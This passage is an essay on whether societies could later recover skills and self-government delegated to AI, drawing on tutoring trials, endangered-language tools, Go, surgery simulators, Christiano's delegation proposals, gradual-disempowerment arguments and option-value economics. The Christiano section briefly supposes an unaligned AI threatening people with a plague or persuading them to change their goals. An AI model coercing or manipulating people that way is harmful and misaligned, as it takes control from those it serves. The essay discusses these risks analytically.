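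So AI can teach, at least when it tutors students and doesn't just give them answers like the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school experiment. But the students took the second test right after the lesson, and the GRE covers material that is in many textbooks and has agreed answers. Relearning how to draft a law or diagnose a rare disease would take years, and the answers would be harder to check.

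People who still have the skill can also check an AI teacher's work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial with 165 pupils in which human tutors reviewed every message that the AI drafted. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. After a long lapse, nobody would be qualified to review the AI's messages.

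### AI tools for endangered languages

Linguists already use AI to help preserve practices close to lapsing. Ikema, a language of the Miyako Islands in Okinawa, has about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026), Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang trained a program to transcribe Ikema using only 6.33 hours of speech, much of it by one man. The best version got 14.8% of characters wrong.

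They then gave a new recording to an expert and a learner to transcribe. The expert worked 19% faster when correcting the program's drafts than when transcribing from scratch, and the learner worked 23% faster. The trial was tiny, with less than four minutes of speech, and the program made more mistakes on the new recording. Even so, any time saved helps when speakers are old and recordings are waiting to be transcribed. Faster transcription makes for a larger archive of Ikema, which is useful to learners but does not give them anyone to talk to.

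Taguchi and colleagues also acknowledge concerns about who owns the project's recordings and how others might misuse them. Ikema has no official spelling, and some speakers find the Japanese script the team used hard to read. A widely used program could make one spelling the standard even though the community never chose it.

Hawaiian educators face similar problems with general-purpose AI. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports that models mistranslate *moʻolelo* (traditional stories and histories) and leave out the *ʻokina*, a letter that can change a word's meaning. Fluent speakers can spot such errors, but people learning a language with no speakers, as Wampanoag was in the 1990s, might adopt them and teach them to their children. Indigenous communities also fear that companies will train AI on their recordings and give nothing back. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech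 Recognition* (2026) describes an alternative, the African research network Masakhane, which treats speakers as experts and starts from what their communities need.

Better software may still not produce speakers. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Chinese language Hakka, argues that AI cannot replace relationships or the passing of a language from one generation to the next, and that it could even make people more dependent on the dominant language. These are arguments rather than findings about Hakka, but they fit the history of Irish, which had teachers and textbooks and still came to be spoken less at home.

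### Where an AI teacher might fall short

An AI may do a job well without using any technique that a person could learn. Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy doesn't steer the camera, so it has no technique for getting round a bend in the bowel. Even when people can learn from a machine, they may learn a new practice rather than the lapsed one. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that professionals now leave more fights on the board unsettled, as the programs do. The change began around 2008, when programs were much weaker, and was greatest in 2016–19. Anyone who relearned Go from today's software would probably play more like today's professionals than like those of 1980.

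A machine's own methods are sometimes teachable, however. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it gives less weight than people do to keeping valuable pieces. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of AlphaZero's concepts and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four improved their scores on a new set of puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain was about one extra puzzle, and the second set may have been easier. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people could restore a practice's function by learning a machine's method. To restore the human method, they would need an AI trained on recordings of people at work, which somebody would have to make before those people stopped.

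Bodily skills take years of practice whoever the teacher is, but AI can make some of that practice more useful. Surgical simulators track how trainees move their instruments, and one system rates their skill every fifth of a second. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* reports a trial with 97 trainees. Those who received AI feedback while removing simulated brain tumours got a higher composite score than those taught in person by experts. Experts who didn't know how each trainee had been taught rated the two groups about the same.

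Hanna, Gad and colleagues pooled four such studies with 268 participants in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) and also found the two kinds of teaching about equally effective. They rate the evidence as weak and say it does not support replacing human instructors. The 97 trainees practised for 90 minutes, whereas a surgeon trains for years and has to cope with bleeding, unusual anatomy and a tired team. A simulator can include these only if its makers know how they behave, which again requires data from real operations.

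Collective knowledge, in Collins's sense, is harder to store because it concerns what a group will accept. A learner can practise conversation with an AI trained on a million recorded sentences, and a trainee judge could hear cases before simulated jurors. This might work well for standards that people recorded in detail before the lapse. But a living community also changes its standards, while the simulation would keep applying those of the last speakers or jurors, or drift towards patterns of its own.

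The simulated community might also be too uniform. Bisht and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to give answers people prefer reduces the variety of its answers. Professional Go players' openings became more alike when they all learned from similar programs, with the four most common patterns rising from roughly a tenth of those played to as much as 37%. A group of human learners could still develop its own sense of which sentences sound natural or which verdicts are fair, as the first Hebrew-speaking children presumably did. The group would then have a living but somewhat new practice.

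Learners also need a reason to spend years on something a machine does better. Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. In a magazine article quoted on a chess forum by towforce (*Article*, 2026), he said that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". But people kept playing Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) recalls sadness among players, followed by much new interest in the game, and Lantz, in *go lives*, describes professionals practising against KataGo.

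Go is a favourable case because people want to watch and play against other people, whereas hardly anyone wants a human to calculate depreciation for its own sake. An AI tutor could make lessons in it cheaper and less dull, but somebody would still have to pay the learners or give them work that used the skill.

### What each way of preserving a practice keeps

People who expect a practice to lapse can prepare for its return in several ways, which keep different parts of it.

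| Method | What it keeps | What it tends to lose | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives of documents and objects | Designs, materials, rules, and failures if makers recorded them | Touch, timing and anything nobody thought to write down | Centuries, with care |
| Video, sound and sensor recordings | Visible and audible technique | The reasons for a choice, and the correction of a learner's mistakes | Decades or more, if someone keeps the files readable |
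| A working AI system | The output, and perhaps a teacher | Human technique, if the system works differently | As long as someone maintains it |
| Master–apprentice schemes | Technique, judgement and experience of teaching | Variety, if only a few pairs take part | A generation, unless apprentices teach in turn |
| Paid practitioners | All of that, plus colleagues who can recognise good work | Skill in rare or difficult cases, if they get too little real work | As long as the money |

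Archives and recordings are cheap, but they leave the next generation to reconstruct the practice. Teaching in person costs more and has to start while someone still has the skill. In California, a programme that began in the early 1990s pairs elders with younger adults, and each pair spends hundreds of hours cooking, driving and talking in the elder's language. Japan pays each person it designates as a "living national treasure" two million yen a year and expects them to train successors.

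A handful of paid practitioners may be too few to maintain a difficult skill alone, as Henrich's model suggests. Recordings would help, because apprentices could compare their work with that of masters who died long ago. The practitioners could show newcomers what to look for in the recordings. They could also correct an AI tutor, as the British tutors did. For example, a hospital that used AI to read most of its X-rays could keep a small group of radiologists to read some new scans unaided, record their reasoning, and check what the AI teaches trainees. They would need a steady supply of new cases, because diseases and scanners change and old images would gradually stop preparing them for current work.

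## The case for and against delegating now and resuming later

It makes sense to keep some radiologists in practice if people may one day want to read X-rays themselves again. Paul Christiano, who studies AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has proposed delegating on a much larger scale. AI systems would earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, and people would decide later how to use the resulting wealth and power.

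### Influence now, decisions later

In 2019 Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns unaligned AI systems that pursue their own goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system uses to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money.

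Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy its methods. By symmetry, each group should on average end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would still hold 99% of the total. They would not need to know in advance how they wanted to use that influence.

Christiano thinks this is only approximately true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn to align AI, which would leave them without a reliable AI to carry out the copied strategy. Others arise because people are easy to harm and to persuade. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could threaten them with a plague, or talk them into wanting something else. His list does not include the possibility that people might forget how to do what they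 had delegated.

In 2021 Christiano proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. Two rivals could each leave the competing to an AI while they worked out what they wanted, then tell their AI systems how to use what they had gained. They could instead agree to stop competing until they had settled their differences, but then they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage.

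Christiano imagines people meanwhile leading recognizable lives, arguing about their values, raising children and changing slowly. He had in mind ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, though he doubted that people would really get so long. He thinks waiting would lose only about a billionth of the future's value per year, because settling other star systems takes so long anyway. If he is right, this is a strong point in favour of the plan, because people who came back rusty could take decades to retrain and lose almost nothing, provided their AI systems kept them safe in the meantime.

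The plan to delegate now and resume later lets people keep deliberating, but it assumes that they will still be able to decide when they return. Deliberation and competition are hard to separate, because people learn much about the world by running things. Councillors who had not managed a budget for 25 years might have clear ideals but little sense of what those ideals would cost.

### Whether good reasoning survives without competition

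In reply to Christiano, Wei Dai raised the deeper worry that standards of reasoning might drift without competition. Today's habits of careful reasoning come largely from the European Enlightenment, and Dai thinks they spread mainly because societies that had them conquered others, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. If so, competition has done much to keep people reasonable. Without it, standards might change the way clothing fashions do, since people also adopt beliefs to show which group they belong to.

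Christiano answered that he saw little empirical evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. Many historical declines involved violence or insecure property, and he was imagining a world where people were safe and well off. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future, but he thought standards were already slipping badly. His examples included people who judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex and friends who were certain fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. He also asked what would make people abandon bad ideas if they suffered no harm from holding them.

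Dai and Christiano gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it could easily be more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the losses from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. Neither man based his estimates on data.

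Persson and Tabellini's work on democratic capital gives Dai some support, since they found stronger evidence for the influence of other democracies than for the influence of a country's own past. But a country may follow its neighbours because it admires them, without any pressure to compete.

Christiano and Dai disagree less about what to do than one would expect from their estimates. Christiano calls it scary to give up the check that competition provides, and suggests keeping safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be the best place to live. He also thinks most of the easy losses would come from people locking in a mistaken view, for example by having an AI enforce it for ever, and he favours restricting some commitments of that kind. Those restrictions seem right even if Dai's estimate is closer to the truth, because a society that has reasoned badly for fifty years can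 still recover if it has not bound its successors.

### The argument for permanent loss

The case against the plan is that people who delegate a practice may never get it back. The argument has four premises, each of which has some evidence for and against it:

1. People will stop practising what they delegate. The Finnish accountants did, but Go professionals went on playing.
2. A lapsed practice decays. Boeing pilots navigated badly without their flight computer, though people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.
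3. The decay outlasts the means of recovery. The Polar Inuit could not rebuild their kayaks unaided, but Hebrew regained native speakers after about 1,700 years.
4. No adequate replacement exists. Modern Hebrew may not satisfy someone who wanted the ancient language, but Portland cement replaced Roman concrete for most purposes.

A practice may begin to lapse before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train workers for it and students have less reason to spend years learning it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the takeover more likely. The drop in hiring of young Americans for jobs exposed to AI could be an early sign, although it has other possible causes.

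The third premise is the hardest to defend as a general rule. It is doubtful when a practice has left good records and a beginner can easily see whether an attempt has worked, and AI teachers could make recovery even easier. It is much more plausible for a practice like medical diagnosis, where only a trained person can spot many of the mistakes.

The fourth premise depends on what people valued. An AI that calculates depreciation correctly can adequately replace an accountant doing it by hand. But an AI that decided what a community ought to want could not adequately replace the community's own deliberation, because Christiano's plan exists to protect that deliberation. The argument is therefore weak for most trades and more serious for self-government. Even so, countries have restored democracy after decades of dictatorship, though other democracies still existed at the time.

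### How many former practitioners would be left

The number of former practitioners who could lead a revival falls each year after recruitment stops. Suppose the members of a profession are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 when this happens. After t years, (40 − t)/40 of them are still under 65, so half are left after 20 years and none after 40.

Teachers need experience as well as being young enough, and a 60-year-old who last did the work at 26 will not teach it well. The third column of the table counts only people who had at least ten years' experience when the work stopped, assuming that everyone started at 25 and that the work stopped when recruitment did. The last column shows how many could still teach if people could do so until they were 80. All the figures are shares of the original profession and ignore early deaths.

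| Years since the work stopped | Under 65 | Under 65 with ten years' experience | Under 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 88% |
| 30 | 25% | 0% | 63% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 55 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of this decline would happen within the span that Christiano imagined. After ten years, half the original profession would be experienced and still of working age, and a revival would mostly require refresher courses. After 30 years, nobody with experience would still be of working age, so retired people would have to teach beginners. After 45 years, the last person with ten years' experience would turn 80.

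Real professions could lose their experienced members sooner. If firms had cut hiring for ten years before the work stopped, the members would already be older when it stopped. The table also counts people who have moved to other work and may not want to return. On the other hand, better medicine could keep people fit to teach for longer, and Christiano expects technology to advance very quickly over the same period.

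### Whether institutions would let people back in

Even people who could do the work again might not get the chance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and firms serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If AI supplied a state's labour, revenue and security, its leaders would lose little by taking away citizens' rights.

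The same reasoning applies to bringing people back into work that had been delegated to AI. A ministry that had relied on AI for 30 years would have to train novices, accept slower and worse work while they learned, and perhaps fall behind rival countries that kept using AI. The novices would have little bargaining power, because the ministry could manage without them. People could therefore lose a practice permanently even though they were still capable of relearning it.

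Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that rebuilding lost expertise would have to compete for money with urgent problems and with AI that already does the job. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions take 15 to 20 years to lose the capacity to recover, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. The simulations describe a future that may never happen, so these numbers illustrate the argument but give it little support.

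Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people would still own the capital and hold government office after their labour had lost its value. They could tax what AI earned, and aligned AI could represent their interests and warn them if they were losing control. Because the change would be gradual, they could also deal with problems as they appeared. Davidson thinks it would be a mistake to keep well-aligned AI out of decisions it could make better than people. He accepts that power could end up with a few owners and officials, and guesses that this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite successful technical alignment.

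Kulveit has answered that formal power can remain after real power is gone. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money.

Davidson makes a good case that some people would keep control, but this doesn't solve the problem of readmission. If a few hundred people owned the AI systems that ran a country, they could refuse to let anybody else take part in running it, and might have good reasons of their own for doing so.

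Institutions sometimes readmit people they could do without. Japan's courts had tried defendants without juries for 66 years and could have continued indefinitely, but the government brought laypeople back in 2009. However, the politicians who passed the law still depended on voters, and that might no longer be true after a long delegation across many areas.

People would therefore do best to settle the terms for taking tasks back before they delegate them, while others still need their work. Christiano makes a similar point about two rivals, Alice and Bob, who would both promise to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up stronger. Afterwards, the stronger one has no reason to make that promise. A law could, for instance, end each delegation after ten years unless citizens voted to renew it. The law would protect citizens only if somebody could still enforce it, which is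 a reason for people to keep running courts and elections after they have delegated most other work.

### The value of keeping the option open

Nobody knows whether people will want a given practice back, but economists have a way to value choices made under this kind of uncertainty. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when development could be postponed but not undone. Economists call the extra value of waiting to learn more before making an irreversible choice option value, or quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises when the future is uncertain, an action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

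Suppose a country hands its X-ray reading to AI and will review the decision in 20 years. There is a 20% chance that the AI will have disappointed people by then, in which case resuming the human practice would be worth £10 billion. Otherwise, resuming would cost £5 billion in retraining and worse care. These figures are invented.

| Policy | AI disappoints (20%) | AI does well (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
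| Never resume | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Resume whatever happens | +£10 billion | −£5 billion | −£2 billion |
| Wait, then resume only if the AI disappoints | +£10 billion | £0 | +£2 billion |

A planner who had to choose today between always resuming and never resuming would give up the practice. But if the country keeps some practitioners, it can wait and choose when it knows more. The option value is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the best average result of choosing now:

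E[max(resume, don't resume)] − max(E[resume], E[don't resume]) = 2 − 0 = £2 billion

E is the average over the possible outcomes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that this difference is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion.

If a reserve of radiologists cost £50 million a year, the country would pay £1 billion over 20 years to keep an option worth £2 billion. Because the costs come before the benefits, the comparison also depends on the discount rate. The reserve would be worthwhile at 5% a year, but not at 7%.

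The result also depends on whether the loss would be permanent. If a later generation could rebuild the practice without a reserve by spending an extra £3 billion, keeping the reserve would save that sum only in the one case in five where people wanted the practice back. The average saving would be £600 million, which is less than the reserve costs. A cautious government should therefore concentrate on trades that would be very hard to rebuild, rather than keep a reserve for every trade that AI takes over.

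Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision. Delegation to AI doesn't fit that assumption well. People can learn how AI performs over 20 years only by letting it do the work, which is a reason to delegate and keep a reserve rather than wait. They may also need the reserve to learn anything, because it is harder to tell whether the AI has become worse at reading X-rays if nobody can read them unaided. The Finnish accountants, for example, could not list what their program had been doing for them.

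It can take a long time to find out what a practice is worth. Cattani and colleagues estimate that the best Cremonese violins took almost a century to be recognized, so a patron in 1750 would have had little reason to pay for a reserve of makers. Refusing may not have been a mistake, since later makers have built violins that many players like at least as well.

### How large a reserve, and at what cost

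The United States Navy faced a similar choice when, for the first time, it had no new nuclear submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a RAND study, compared keeping more designers than the remaining work required with letting their numbers fall and rebuilding later, and found that keeping them was cheaper. The best number of designers was about 800 at the Electric Boat shipyard and 1,050 at Newport News, including those needed for current work. These numbers could vary by a few hundred, depending on when the next design began and how much work it involved. The Navy would also have to spend $30–35 million a year to keep enough designers at one of its own research centres.

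*Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, RAND's earlier study of British submarine building, advised the Ministry of Defence to keep a core of designers through periods of low demand.

These studies are the best available guide to the cost of a reserve, but the Navy knew roughly how long it would have to pay, because it expected to begin designing another submarine in about 2014. A country keeping a reserve in case AI falls short would have no such end date. At $30–35 million a year, even the Navy's research centre would cost $1.2–1.4 billion over 40 years.

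The size of a reserve mainly determines how fast a profession could grow back. If 400 radiologists each trained one newcomer every five years, and the newcomers then did the same, their number would double every five years and reach 6,400 after 20, ignoring retirements. A reserve of 200 would need 25 years. Halving the reserve therefore delays full recovery by only five years, which may be acceptable if the AI is still working tolerably well, but if it failed suddenly, patients could not wait even 20 years.

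A reserve can't be tiny, however. Henrich's model predicts that a hard skill will decline if the number of learners falls below a threshold, N*, although good teaching and recordings should lower that threshold. The reserve also has to keep recruiting. If careers last 40 years, a reserve of 400 needs ten newcomers a year who are willing to train for work that AI already does. At £125,000 a year each, including overheads, the 400 would cost the £50 million assumed in the example.

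### Practices kept for show

Someone could object that the people in a reserve would only be acting out their work. A radiologist whose readings nobody uses has no patient to worry about and no colleague waiting for the answer. Schank and colleagues suggested that spare designers could keep improving an existing submarine or draw new ones that the Navy might never build, but warned that even doing both might not maintain their skills as well as a real project would.

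The philosopher J. C. Nyíri's distinction between primary and secondary traditions helps show when the objection applies. In *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, Nyíri (1988) calls a tradition secondary if people could in principle pass on its content in words, though perhaps less conveniently. In a primary tradition, the knowledge can be separated from the way people hand it down only in a different kind of setting, so the knowledge ends if the tradition does. A reserve should be able to preserve a secondary tradition quite well, but moving a primary tradition into a reserve may be enough to change it.

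Nyíri believes that primary traditions exist, but he admits that computer programs that diagnosed diseases trouble him. Their makers had extracted rules of thumb from experienced doctors, and the programs applied these rules without belonging to any tradition. If a machine could do that in the 1980s, medical diagnosis may depend less on its traditional setting than doctors suppose.

The carpenters at Guédelon are a good counterexample to the objection. Nobody needed the castle they built, yet what they learned there helped to rebuild the roof of Notre-Dame. But carpenters can see their mistakes, because a badly cut joint doesn't fit. A judge in a mock trial gets no such correction, and knows that nobody will go to prison.

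The remedy is to give the reserve real work. Radiologists could read one scan in every hundred before seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital could act on their reading unless the AI strongly disagreed. They would then have real patients, but this would cause some delay and perhaps a few mistakes that the AI alone would not have made. Letting the AI overrule them more often would make patients safer but leave the radiologists with less responsibility. Sahoo proposes something similar for government, where people would have to deliberate on some important decisions, even if this is less efficient, because the ability fades with disuse.

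A small reserve of skilled people would not be enough to preserve self-government. Four hundred expert radiologists can preserve radiology for everyone else, but if only four hundred people knew how to govern, handing power back to them would create an oligarchy. Large numbers of ordinary citizens would have to practice governing, as they do in Japan when courts choose them at random to serve as lay judges.
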